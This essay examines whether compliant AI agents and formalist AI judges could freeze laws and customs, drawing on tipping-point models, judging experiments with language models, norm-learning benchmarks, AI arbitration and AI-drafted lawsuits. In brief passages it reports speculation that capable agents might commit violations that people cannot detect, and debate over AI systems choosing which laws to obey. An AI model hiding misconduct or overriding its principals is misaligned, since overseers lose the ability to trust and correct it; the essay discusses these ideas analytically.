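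Gillian Hadfield identified a more general form of this problem in 1992. As Rubin summarizes her argument, the existing rules affect which disputes arise, so judges see a biased sample of them and can't find the efficient rule even if they want to. Compliant AI agents would bias the sample further.

### How many people it takes to change a custom

Customs change without judges, as each person who switches makes it easier for the next. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) explains that such change therefore often begins slowly and then speeds up. For example, people's disapproval did much to reduce smoking in public places well before there were comprehensive bans. Theorists call the level of adoption beyond which nearly everyone follows a "tipping point".

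In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues looked for a tipping point in online groups. They repeatedly paired up each group's members and rewarded partners who gave the same name to a pictured face. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers began to insist on a different one. When the confederates made up about a quarter of a group, the rest tended to adopt their name, while smaller minorities generally failed. The members' only reason to prefer one name to another was to match their partners. People who profit from a norm, or think it sacred, would presumably hold out for longer.

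Suppose nevertheless that people switch to a new norm once 25% of those they meet follow it. If everyone they meet is human, a quarter of the population has to switch first. If 40% of those they meet are AI agents that keep to the old norm, only 60% of encounters are with people, so about 42% of people must switch before the new norm appears in a quarter of encounters. If agents made up 60% of encounters, the figure would be about 63%. At 75%, reformers would have to persuade everybody to reach the threshold, so nobody would be left to switch because of it.

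However, people may not treat an AI agent's behavior as evidence of what is acceptable. If they ignored the agents entirely, the threshold would return to 25% of people, and if they gave an agent half the weight of a person, it would be about 33%. The weight they give agents would depend largely on the setting. A customer who knows she is talking to a company's agent may discount its formal manners, but she may not know which emails in her inbox came from people.

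The agents might also follow the change. An agent that copied whatever most people did would switch once more than half of them had. In the example, 42% of people would still have to switch to start the change, because the agents would still be following the old norm at that point. But when more than 50% of people had switched, the agents would join them, and the share of encounters that followed the new norm would jump from 30% to 70%. Cautious people who were waiting for 60% of their encounters to follow the new norm would then switch at once, whereas without the agents they would have waited until 60% of people had switched.

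Copying the majority would thus slow a change down at the start and speed it up near the end. The later speed-up may not help most reformers, because they fail at the start. If the agents instead copied people in proportion, so that a tenth of the agents followed the new norm when a tenth of people did, they would have no effect on the threshold in this simple model. It would be worse if each agent counted other agents as well as people, because the agents would then wait until about 83% of people had adopted the new norm.

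### Laws that people ought to break

The worry about norms that stop changing is moral as well as practical. Kenward and Sinclair, in *Machine Morality, Moral Progress, and the Looming Environmental Disaster* (2021), warn that machines that encode the present moral consensus could hold back moral progress. A society that accepts a grave injustice has a consensus in favor of it, or at least a settled habit of not objecting. An AI agent built to follow that consensus would help carry out the injustice more reliably than people with private doubts would.

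Kolt and colleagues hold that a well-aligned AI system would refuse to obey laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less sure about a case like a tax law that mainly harms a minority with too little political power to change it. An AI system that obeys the law helps take the minority's money, but one that picks which laws to follow could weaken the principle that the law applies equally to everyone. They mention international human rights law as a possible standard for such choices, though it would presumably settle more cases of persecution than of unfair taxation.

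People in this position have sometimes turned to civil disobedience, openly breaking a law to protest against it or another law. AI agents could make that harder by refusing to help. Suppose a city bans sharing food in its parks, and volunteers want to defy the ban in public. They need to rent a van and buy food. A sympathetic human supplier might not ask what it was for, but an agent that refused to assist with unlawful acts would ask or work it out, and then turn them away.

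A more direct threat is perfect enforcement, in which officials use AI to detect and penalize every breach. This differs from perfect compliance by AI agents, although the same technology could bring about both. According to Kolt and colleagues, lawmakers write most laws assuming that officials will catch only some violations, and the public tolerates many breaches. For instance, a driver may exceed the speed limit in a medical emergency, and few people would want a car that prevented it.

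Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, fears that perfect enforcement would crush civil disobedience. For example, AI agents could police online conversation, and people might face penalties before they could challenge a law in court. He adds that such enforcement would give great power to whoever controlled the agents, whether an authoritarian government or an AI company with a business interest in which laws the agents enforced.

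In the earlier calculation, though, perfect enforcement could at first increase the number of challenges that courts hear. If officials penalized all 1,000 of the remaining breaches and one person in a hundred contested the penalty, judges would again hear ten challenges a year. This increase would not last if the penalties frightened people into obeying. It would not happen if people had no practical way to appeal, or if an appeal cost far more than the fine. Kolt's fear is therefore most justified where penalties are automatic and hearings are slow.

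AI agents that were less obedient than their designers hoped wouldn't do much to help norms change either. Kolt suggests that very capable agents might avoid open violations while committing others that people can't readily detect. A protester breaks the law openly because she wants an argument about whether the law is right. Secret violations wouldn't start that argument, but they would still do the harm of lawbreaking.

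### Changing norms without breaking them

Most legal change doesn't require anyone to break a law. If an AI agent defers to the procedure for changing rules as well as to the current rules, it can strictly obey today's law and still switch to a new statute on the day it takes effect, probably faster than people would.

Suppose the legislature has a 5% chance each year of repealing the rule in the earlier calculation. Before the agents arrived, the courts and legislature together would have ended the rule in about 4 years on average. After the agents arrived, they would take about 14 years, compared with 50 for the courts alone. If campaigners then brought five deliberate test cases a year, each with the same 2% chance of success, the average would drop to about 6 years. Test cases don't require thousands of ordinary breaches, only a few determined people who are willing to break the rule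 or can bring it before a judge some other way.

So the rule changes almost as quickly as before if people make the extra effort. Nobody has to organize ordinary breaches. A person who breaks a rule for her own convenience and then fights the fine may test the rule without meaning to. Deliberate campaigns need money and lawyers, so Hirshleifer's objection applies more strongly to them. An industry association could replace the missing lawsuits fairly easily, but people with little money who each lose a little under a bad rule might not. Law might keep changing, but more often in favor of those who can pay for campaigns.

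Legislators also need a way to learn that a rule is bad. When thousands of people ignore it, officials can see that something is wrong even if none of them sues. AI agents that comply without complaint remove that signal. They could provide a better one if their owners had them record the burdens of compliance and what it achieved. A dog-walking service, for example, could report that it had leashed 50,000 dogs in places where no one was nearby, which is the evidence that the courts in the earlier example never received. This would help only if someone published the figures and legislators cared about them.

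This reply works less well for customs, which have no formal procedure for change. A legislature can sometimes shift them indirectly. Leibo and colleagues cite research on same-sex marriage in the United States, where states legalized it at different times, so researchers could compare attitudes before and after. The results suggest that legalization itself made people more accepting. During the COVID-19 pandemic, laws on social distancing also sometimes changed before informal norms did. But legislatures ignore most customs, and public disapproval of smoking came before changes in the law.

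An agent might also find grounds for resistance within the norms themselves. As Leibo and colleagues point out, rejecting or trying to change a norm can itself be normative. Many demands for reform come from people who think their identity or principles require it. For example, a community might respect a doctor who refuses to report her patients to the police, even where the law requires her to. An agent that deferred to the community's norms as a whole might then decline to report the patients too, or at least leave the decision to the doctor.

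This works best when the community already recognizes the form of resistance. The first people to object to an accepted practice usually have the support of only a small group, such as a congregation or a political club. An agent could resist with them only if it deferred to that group rather than to the wider society, so whoever chose the relevant community would decide in advance whether the agent could resist. If developers instead told agents to use their own judgment, any mistake the agents shared would do far more damage than the mistakes of a few protesters who risk their own freedom to persuade everyone else.

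Slowing change can also protect good norms, however. Suppose that the officials in a town don't take bribes, but each would start if a quarter of the colleagues she met did. If AI agents that never take bribes made up 40% of those colleagues, about 42% of the human officials, rather than 25%, would have to become corrupt before the rest followed. The same arithmetic that hinders reformers would hinder the spread of corruption. People therefore have good reason to want agents that are stubborn about bribery, where the norm is good and likely to remain so, but much less reason to want agents that are equally stubborn about which dogs need a leash, where the right answer depends on facts that nobody has yet brought to court.

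## Do AI systems apply norms more rigidly than people do?

A dog owner who gets to court still needs a judge willing to make an exception for the empty forest. In Gennaioli and Shleifer's model, judges make exceptions when they strongly disagree with the current rule. If AI systems take over some of the judging, norms could stop changing even if people keep breaking them, because the systems might hear every case without ever concluding that a rule needs an exception.

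### How a rule hardens in software

In *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2019) raised this worry about courts that combine human judges with AI. In such a court, a program might advise the judge, or decide small claims that the loser can appeal to a human. Crootof argued that translating legal rules and procedures into software, which these courts require, makes the rules and procedures harder to change. She called this technological-legal lock-in.

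Changing code can become as hard as amending a statute, partly because offices build their routines around a program and the groups that benefit from the current version lobby to keep it. Software is also less visible. People know when a legislature passes a law, but they tend to take the options on a screen as given. Crootof compares this to the highways and zoning rules that some American communities used after 1948 to maintain neighborhood segregation, which people later described as the result of choice.

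A program that learned from past decisions also goes on reflecting them until somebody pays to retrain it. Judges notice when attitudes around them change, and eventually they retire and younger people replace them. This difference matters a great deal in the common law, which is already conservative because each decision that relies on a precedent strengthens that precedent. The law has still adapted, largely because judges bring new attitudes to old rules. Software would add to the law's inertia and weaken the influence of those new attitudes, which are the main source of change.

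A human judge's power to override the program may not be enough to prevent unfair results. Courts would adopt such programs partly to limit human discretion to unusual cases, and Crootof points out that social change can make unfair results common. Suppose a program recommends eviction whenever rent is 14 days late, and the town's employers later switch from weekly to monthly pay. Many more tenants now pay late, so each case looks routine and none seems to call for an override.

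Crootof accepts that lock-in can be useful, since societies deliberately make constitutions hard to amend. But she worries about who would choose the rules. A company might lock in whatever suits its business, and even an elected legislature would bind later voters to its own views.

She wrote before language models could draft a plausible judgment. A court can now give a model the text of a statute and swap in the new text when the legislature amends it, without rewriting any code. Whether rules would still harden depends largely on how the model applies the text, and researchers have started to compare models with judges.

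### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that US federal judges had already decided in an experiment. Spamann and Kloehn ran that experiment for *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (2016), adapting a real case from an international tribunal. They gave each judge 55 minutes and briefs on one simple legal issue. They varied whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision.

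Sympathy influenced the judges' decisions, while precedent had little effect. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, as had a group of students in the same experiment. Posner and Saran then reworded their prompts in several ways to try to get the model to decide more like the judges. The first version of their paper reports "little success", and a later revision reports none. They conclude that GPT-4o is a formalist, meaning it decides by the stated rule or precedent and gives no weight to sympathy or other outside considerations.

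In a passage that the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton (2025) quotes, Posner and Saran argue that the professional judges' apparent weakness is really a strength, because people can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. They add that GPT-4o decided almost exactly as the students did, so unless students are better judges than professionals, GPT-4o must be worse than the professionals.

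The experiment doesn't settle this. Spamann and Kloehn chose characteristics of the defendant that were legally irrelevant, so the judges went easier on the likable defendant and harder on the unlikable one, which many people would call prejudice rather than mercy. They also describe the precedent as weak, so the judges may have had a sound legal reason to give it little weight. If so, GPT-4o's deference to it was poor legal reasoning even by a formalist's standards. The sample was also small, with about 32 judges in total and about eight for each of the four versions of the case.

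### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

In a larger experiment, the judges look less compassionate and the models even more consistent. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a fictitious lawsuit over a car accident, in which they had to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law. Some judges imagined they sat in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. The others imagined they sat in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, a standard that leaves more to the judge than a fixed rule does.

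Klerman and Spamann report that judges followed the law about 77% of the time in Wyoming and less than half the time in South Dakota. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran later gave the same task to newer language models. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time, under both the rule and the standard. In an April 2026 lecture, summarized in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Eric Posner said that the judges had reached inconsistent results and had occasionally got the facts or the law wrong, while the models made no mistakes.

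Following Klerman and Spamann, *Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the law as an error, but Posner and Saran caution that a departure may not be lawless. A standard gives judges discretion, so a judge in South Dakota who weighs the connections to each state in an unexpected way may be doing her job. This defense is weaker for Wyoming, where almost a quarter of the judges departed from a clear rule. We can't tell from their decisions alone whether they thought the rule gave an unfair result or were careless in an exercise with no real parties.

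If the judges had bent the law out of compassion, the more sympathetic party should have won more often. Klerman and Spamann varied which party was more sympathetic and found no evidence of an effect, in a group about twice as large as the one in the war crimes experiment. However, their summary of the work, *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023), reports some bias toward plaintiffs.

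Another finding in the paper complicates the idea that people are flexible and machines are rigid. Judges who were supposed to apply the modern standard tended to decide by the place of the accident, which is the older approach, so some of their departures from the law were themselves rigid. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which the paper calls formalist, applied the newer law.

Applying a norm strictly doesn't in itself keep it from changing, since a strict system would apply a new statute just as strictly as the old one. Strict application freezes norms mainly where they change through the way people apply them, which includes much of the common law and nearly all custom.

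### Law or justice, but not both

Formalism may also be the wrong name for what the models do. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Its six experiments used short written cases in which following the rules conflicted with doing justice, and produced about 50,000 decisions. People balanced rules and justice. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in the reasons they gave. When told to decide justly, they disregarded the legal rules.

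Suppose a tenant paid her rent late because she was in the hospital, and her lease allows eviction for late payment. A human judge trying to follow the law might still look for a way to treat the payment as on time, and one trying only to be fair might still worry about a landlord who had relied on the lease. Katz and Zamir's results suggest that a model would evict the tenant if told to follow the law and protect her if told to be fair, with little compromise between the two. The rigidity they found applies to whichever value the model is told to follow, not only to the letter of the law.

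Posner and Saran failed to change GPT-4o's behavior, but Katz and Zamir made the models they tested somewhat less formalist by telling them to consider sympathy for the parties, or by asking them to predict what a judge would decide instead of deciding for themselves. The models remained far more rigid than people. Supplying precedents had little effect on them, although precedent had strongly affected GPT-4o in the war crimes appeal. Perhaps a precedent adds little when the case already has a clear rule.

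In other roles, language models behave more like people. According to NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, the psychologist Pekka Santtila and his colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet act as jurors in sexual assault cases. The models varied less than human jurors and had a higher threshold for convicting, but they showed the same psychological biases. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2026) finds that models depart from legal doctrine in some of the same ways ordinary people do. When judging negligence, for example, both laypeople and models give more weight to whether someone did what others do than to the costs and benefits of taking more care.

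These models evidently learned a lot about how people bend and misread rules. They do the same when the task calls for an ordinary person's answer, but mostly don't when the task is to act as a judge. Eric Posner attributes this to the models having learned judging from what he calls the "official story". Judges write opinions that justify their decisions by rules, whatever else influenced them, so a model trained on millions of pages of opinions has seen the justifications but not most of the motives.

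### Rules that nobody states

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the relevant law. Customs are usually unwritten, so a system can also be rigid about them by failing to notice what people currently enforce. Two recent studies test whether language models can learn a community's unwritten rules by watching it. Gillian Hadfield, who developed the idea of normative competence, co-wrote both.

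*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or other public space with several other characters. The newcomer has an errand, such as taking a seat and then leaving. The community has a hidden norm, such as using a particular door to leave or standing in a zigzag line. Anyone can break the norm, but a red X then appears on them for everyone to see. The researchers made up 50 arbitrary norms so that a model couldn't succeed by remembering real customs.

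The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm from what others do and what earns them an X. The researchers then test it in new situations, where the shortest route always breaks the norm, without letting it revise its conclusion. Their main measure, joint success, requires it to finish the whole errand without violations. Claude Opus 5 achieved joint success in 55.3% of tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%, although Opus 5 scored 95.7% on the errands alone. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its joint success rose to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not working out the norm rather than being unable to follow it.

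Human participants reached 88.0%, but this overstates typical human performance because Li and colleagues report only the best result for each norm. Fifty participants each tried two norms from a set of 25, so about four people attempted each one. The researchers included the human test mainly to check that the tasks were solvable.

How the models learned is more directly relevant to change. The stronger models improved quickly for about 50 steps and improved little after that, even though they were still breaking the norm and receiving penalties. They learned most from penalties for their own violations, less from penalties for other characters, and almost nothing from watching others act without penalty. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that it must keep its distance from characters in other groups. It held to this conclusion while other characters made 173 unpenalized moves that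 contradicted it, and abandoned it only after being penalized itself.

NormGym keeps each norm fixed, so it doesn't directly test whether models notice a change. But its results suggest that some changes would be much harder to notice than others. Suppose the staff at a café start objecting when customers move chairs between tables. An AI-controlled robot that moves a chair gets a complaint and learns the new rule. If the staff later stop caring, nobody announces it, and the only evidence is that people move chairs without complaint. The models barely used that kind of evidence. The robot also can't learn from its own experience, because it no longer moves chairs.

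Agents like this would pick up new restrictions fairly well but be slow to drop old ones, so customs would tend to get stricter, as leash law did when unnecessary precautions never reached a court. People have the same difficulty to some degree, but they gossip, ask one another, and sometimes test a custom by breaking it to see what happens.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in *Reading the Room*, where a small language model tried to join a group of other models debating exam questions. The group shared its reasoning only with members who followed a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble", and replied "No response." to anyone else. When the newcomer had only a record of its last ten debates to learn from, it largely failed to follow the norm. It did better when the researchers added a separate component that inferred the norm and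 edited its messages, though the results depended heavily on the type of norm and the model used for the component.

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual group members habits that nobody enforced, and the newcomers copied these along with the norm. In one case the norm was to include a certain symbol, but the model described it as also requiring a second symbol and two unrelated words. The researchers next capped messages at 200 words and gave some members wasteful habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Preschool children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside. The models kept copying, and when the best model ran the added component, accuracy and compliance with the norm both fell by more than half.

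A system that can't tell a habit from a rule would preserve customs that nobody insists on. But stronger models may be less prone to this. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other characters an irrelevant habit. The model succeeded every time on six of the eight, and it never mistook the habit for the norm.

### Which kinds of rigidity an update can cure

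An AI system may apply an outdated or unsuitable norm because its training data are old, because it tends to follow the letter of a rule over its purpose, or because someone told it to be strict. The resulting behavior looks the same, but each cause needs a different remedy.

Retraining helps most when a model's data is out of date. Crootof wanted courts to have binding schedules for retraining and money set aside to pay for it, and she notes a proposal by the law professor Eugene Volokh to replace AI judges every three years. Even so, retraining may work slowly. Suppose courts applied a rule in 10,000 published decisions before a higher court overruled it last year, and have applied the new rule in 100 decisions since. If a developer retrains a model tomorrow, its training data will still contain a hundred times as many decisions that follow the old rule as follow the new one.

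Giving the model the current text along with each case should work better. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm in NormGym more than doubled its joint success, but those norms were invented, so it had no earlier version to set aside. The car accident is a closer comparison, because GPT-5 applied South Dakota's standard even though the place-of-the-accident rule is old and well known. A law that changed after the model's training would be a harder test, and neither experiment included one. Custom has no official text to supply, and Wynn and colleagues point out that customs vary too much and change too fast for training data to keep up.

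Updating a model may not make it less formalist. Posner and Saran found perfect adherence to the law in GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, though not in every model they tested, and they see AI becoming more strictly formalist over time. If Eric Posner is right about the official story, training a model on more recent opinions would teach it newer rules but leave its attitude toward them unchanged. Developers could try to train the attitude directly. Li and colleagues trained a small model to choose permissible actions and judge those of others, which raised its joint success on unfamiliar norms from zero to 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from watching other characters.

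Instructions are the easiest cause of rigidity to fix, and possibly the easiest to overlook. Crootof describes an experiment in which programmers automated the enforcement of a New York speed limit. Those told to implement the letter of the law wrote software that issued an average of about 498 tickets for a set of driving data, while those told to implement its intent wrote software that issued an average of 1.5 for the same data. The two groups had made different choices about whether to ticket minor infractions, how much sensor error to allow for, and whether to count several violations close together as one. A driver ticketed by the stricter software might blame the machine for being rigid, but the rigidity came from whoever wrote the programmers' instructions.

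An official could change that brief in an afternoon, which makes lock-in look less likely than Crootof feared, at least for systems that take instructions in ordinary language. But the preprint *What is it like to be a Judge* objects to AI judges partly because they are easy to change: a developer might retrain or replace the model before anyone hears the appeal. The litigant would then be arguing against the reasoning of a system that no longer exists. Courts could keep old versions available, but they would need to decide which version's approach counts as precedent.

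### From one prompt to a court

None of these experiments tested a whole institution. The judges worked alone, with no colleagues to persuade them and no higher court to correct them. Eric Posner similarly thinks AI systems could not easily replace judges who belong to a hierarchy of courts and respond to political and social pressure. A model that won't look for an exception on its own might still accept one that a good lawyer proposed. Katz and Zamir's results give some reason to doubt this, since precedents and a duty to give reasons barely affected their models, but a lawyer can do more than supply a precedent.

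The wording of the prompt matters too. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) concludes that language models' interpretations of legal texts are unstable and out of step with human judgments. This is compatible with Katz and Zamir's finding that models vary less than people, because a model can give nearly the same answer each time it gets the same question but a different one when someone rephrases it. Such variation doesn't help the law much, since it reflects the wording of the question rather than a disagreement about the rule.

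Disagreement among judges, by contrast, can produce opinions that help change the law. Suppose 40 owners go to court for letting their dogs off the leash in empty forests, and one judge in twenty would recognize an exception. If a different judge hears each case, there is about an 87% chance that at least one writes an opinion supporting the exception, which other lawyers can cite and higher courts can consider. Now suppose a single model decides all 40 cases the same way, and there is a one-in-twenty chance that it would recognize the exception. The expected number of owners who win is two in both systems, but with the single model there is a 95% chance that nobody wins and no opinion supports the exception. A human appeals court could still create one, provided that at least one of the 40 owners thought the case was worth the cost of an appeal.

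## Will human courts be left with fewer disputes to decide, or more?

Courts can create exceptions like the one for empty forests only when people bring them disputes, and AI could change how many they bring. It might help people settle their disputes early or take them to private arbitrators, leaving courts with fewer to decide. It might also make lawsuits so cheap that courts get far more disputes than they can handle.

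### Precedents wear out

In common-law countries, a court decision resolves one dispute and helps people predict how courts will resolve similar ones. This matters even where a legislature wrote the rule. Norum points out in *Changing All the Time* that nearly every American court relies on the common law to interpret statutes and the Constitution.

In the 1970s, William Landes and Richard Posner proposed treating precedents as a capital stock that provides information about what courts will do. The stock loses value as business practices, technology and statutes change, because old decisions fit new disputes less well. Courts therefore have to keep deciding cases to replace outdated precedents.

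Suppose courts add 100 useful precedents a year in some field, and 5% of the existing ones stop being useful each year. The stock settles at 2,000, where gains and losses are equal. If the number of new decisions halves, the stock shrinks slowly toward 1,000, reaching about 1,600 after ten years and 1,360 after twenty. The share of precedents more than ten years old rises from about 60% before the drop to about 75% ten years later. The stock would shrink much faster in a field such as the law on a new technology, if 20% of precedents stopped being useful each year. The same halving would then reduce it by a third in five years.

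Ordinarily, a shrinking stock of precedents would tend to refill itself. When precedents are old or few, the two sides in a dispute have less guidance and are more likely to disagree about who would win. More disputes therefore go to trial, and judges write new decisions.

### When both sides expect the same result

AI that predicts court decisions could interrupt this process. Suppose a claimant sues for 100, and a trial would cost each side 10. The claimant thinks she has a 70% chance of winning, so she won't settle for less than 60. The defendant thinks her chance is 40%, so he won't pay more than 50, and they go to trial. If both consult the same AI system and believe its estimate of 55%, she will accept anything above 45 and he will pay anything up to 65, so they settle.

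The law in this example is still unclear, since a 55% chance is close to a coin toss. The parties settle because they agree about the odds. Settling makes sense for both of them, but no judge resolves the question, so people with similar disputes later lose a precedent that might have helped them.

In *The Legal Singularity* (2023), Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie foresee and welcome a legal order in which almost any legal question has an immediate and just answer. They regard legal uncertainty as a major source of injustice, because it makes legal advice expensive and lets powerful people exploit unclear rules. To show that prediction is feasible, they cite their own models, which predict outcomes under one doctrine of US tax law with more than 90% accuracy. Markou (2026) sets out their argument in *Engineered Autopoiesis* before attacking it.

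Markou and his colleague Simon Deakin reply that law needs uncertainty to adapt. When lawyers argue over whether an old category covers something new, they sometimes change the category. Markou and Deakin think machine learning can imitate how appeals correct past errors, but not how a court breaks with precedent while applying it to new facts.

Aidid and Alarie have a fair answer to part of this, which is that critics who praise legal reasoning as experimentation forget the litigants, whose liberty or property is at stake in the experiment. Markou himself accepts that courts are slow and expensive, and that this does most harm to people who can least afford it. Most disputes also raise no new legal question, so the law would lose little if they were settled early. But even a model that uses the latest rulings depends on courts continuing to issue them. If the parties in unclear cases always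 settle based on its predictions, the model will eventually be predicting how judges would have ruled years ago.

### Private arbitration, with and without people

Disputes can also leave the courts through arbitration, in which a private decision-maker resolves them. The parties usually agree to this in a contract, before any dispute arises. Courts generally enforce an arbitrator's decision, but it creates no binding precedent and often stays confidential.

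American companies put arbitration clauses in many of their contracts with customers and employees, and in 2011 the US Supreme Court let them use these clauses to block class actions. The law professor Myriam Gilles warned in *The Day Doctrine Died* (2016) that whole areas of law, including consumer and employment law, could stop developing as a result.

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the number of federal civil cases in which the parties had lawyers stayed roughly constant from 2005 to 2025. But the total is a poor test of Gilles's warning, because courts can stay busy while certain kinds of cases disappear. In state courts, debt collection lawsuits increased from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, according to Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*. More than 70% of the defendants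 lose because they never respond, and those cases keep a court busy without giving a judge any argument to rule on.

AI could make arbitration much cheaper. The founders of Arbitrus.ai, an AI arbitration service, claim in Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, that it performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the price of resolving a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. For smaller disputes, they claim in a footnote to halve an efficient human arbitrator's bill of $10,500. The company tested the system on 100 hypothetical disputes and reported no invented citations and two poorly supported sources. But it was assessing its own product, and a test on hypothetical disputes can't show how many real ones the service handles. The American Arbitration Association, a much older provider, introduced an AI arbitrator in late 2025 for construction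 disputes argued only on paper, with a human arbitrator reviewing the decisions.

Gandall and his co-founders predict an "Arbitration State" in which private AI systems gradually outcompete public courts. But one scholar cited by Curl and colleagues argues that the Federal Arbitration Act rules out AI arbitrators because it refers to arbitrators with human pronouns, though others disagree. Curl and colleagues see advantages in AI arbitration if both sides freely choose it, since it could relieve the courts and let researchers compare AI with human judges. They acknowledge that companies often impose arbitration on people who have no real choice.

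Arbitration also requires an agreement, which limits how many disputes it can take from the courts. A man who says that a police officer beat him has no contract with the officer requiring arbitration. Arbitration can take over disputes between a bank and its customers much more easily than disputes between citizens and the state.

### More people are suing without lawyers

AI arbitration is new, but people already use chatbots to prepare lawsuits. For about two decades, roughly 11% of US federal civil cases not brought by prisoners involved someone without a lawyer. Shah and Levy found that this share rose to 14.5% in fiscal year 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. There were 41,490 such cases in 2025, up from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023. Nearly all of the increase came from people filing lawsuits rather than defending against them.

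The pattern is consistent with chatbots being responsible. The share rose sharply in the types of case where writing a good complaint is much of the work, such as civil rights and consumer credit. It barely moved in patent and securities cases, which require years of expert work. Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged AI-written text in almost none of those filed before late 2022, in 1% of those from 2023, and in 18% of those from early 2026.

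Shah and Levy acknowledge that none of this proves AI caused the increase, because everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, tried to rule out other causes by using prisoners' petitions in the same districts for comparison. A general change in the courts should have affected both groups. By 2025, the self-represented share had risen 6.6 percentage points more among non-prisoners, or 5.7 points after allowing for an earlier upward trend. All three researchers work for an AI company, but this result comes from public court records.

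Evidence from elsewhere is patchier but points the same way. State courts hear over 90% of American civil cases, and KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) describes a Stanford study of two California counties. More than a third of the civil lawsuits filed there in 2026, excluding debt collection, showed signs of AI writing, though some of those would have reached court without AI. In Germany, MixNews' *Немецкие суды захлестнула волна исков, подготовленных с помощью ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language report that relies on the tabloid *Bild*, says lawsuits over welfare benefits in Baden-Württemberg rose 80% in a year. It also mentions a single claim of 4,500 pages.

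These lawsuits don't seem to succeed more often. Self-represented plaintiffs in federal court lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to a study cited in the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared recent complaints with strong signs of AI drafting to complaints without them. The AI-drafted ones cited more law but won no more often, and courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. AI may have made the complaints worse, or it may have encouraged people with weaker claims to sue.

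Even so, AI may be bringing new people to court. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI drafting were more likely to come from people new to the sample, so habitual litigants don't explain all of the increase. Someone who could never afford a lawyer may be the first to challenge a rule that has burdened people like her for years.

### How a busier court can make less law

Having more cases doesn't help the law develop if judges lack the time to decide the important ones carefully. Imagine a judge who has 1,800 hours a year for 300 cases. Of these, 270 are routine and take 4 hours each, while 30 raise a new legal question and take 24 hours each. If 80 more routine cases arrive, the routine cases take 1,400 hours, and the remaining 400 hours are enough for only 16 of the 30 cases that raise new questions. The judge then has about 27% more cases but makes just over half as many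 careful decisions on unsettled law as before.

Real courts show some of this strain. According to Shah and Levy, by the second quarter of 2025 self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries (motions, responses, orders and hearings) per court in their first six months than before AI. Part of the increase came from the larger number of cases, but entries per case also rose, from 16.9 to 23.3. Yet the cases took no longer to finish than those filed before the COVID-19 pandemic, so courts had apparently absorbed the extra work up to that point.

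Judges disagree about how bad the problem has become since. In Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*, a state judge in Washington says she used to see one or two motions from a person without a lawyer, who can now file ten in 20 minutes. The chief federal judge in New Jersey reports that self-represented filings there rose more than 80% between 2024 and 2026, while the number of judges and staff stayed the same. The chief federal judge in the District of Columbia says he hasn't noticed a significant increase in his own cases, and he finds the AI-assisted filings somewhat more coherent, if longer.

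The extra cases may eventually reach the courts whose decisions count most as precedent. Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move* reports that much of the recent increase in Australian Federal Court filings comes from people appealing a loss in a lower court or tribunal. These appeals let senior judges reconsider a rule, but a badly argued case is a poor basis for doing so. One federal judge told Law360 that AI-written replies sometimes give her reasons to dismiss the filer's own case, because the filer can't tell which arguments help.

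Governments could appoint more judges, but only Congress can create new federal judgeships in the US, and it rarely does. Yonathan Arbel roughly estimates that AI will increase litigation two- to fivefold. Curl and colleagues report that he also calculated that moving all federal and other civil legal aid money into the federal courts would expand their capacity by at most 30%. Courts could instead restrict the use of AI in filings or make it harder to sue, but both would hurt people who can't afford lawyers.

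The remaining option is automation. Overloaded state courts responded to the flood of debt cases by passing work to assistants, and some ran what critics call judgeless courtrooms. Law360 reports that American courts have begun to experiment with AI in debt cases. MixNews reports that Germany's justice ministry is considering letting courts use AI to condense very long claims. Courts may therefore automate because they can't keep up, without deciding that AI would judge better. They would then have less time to guard against the technological-legal lock-in that Crootof described.

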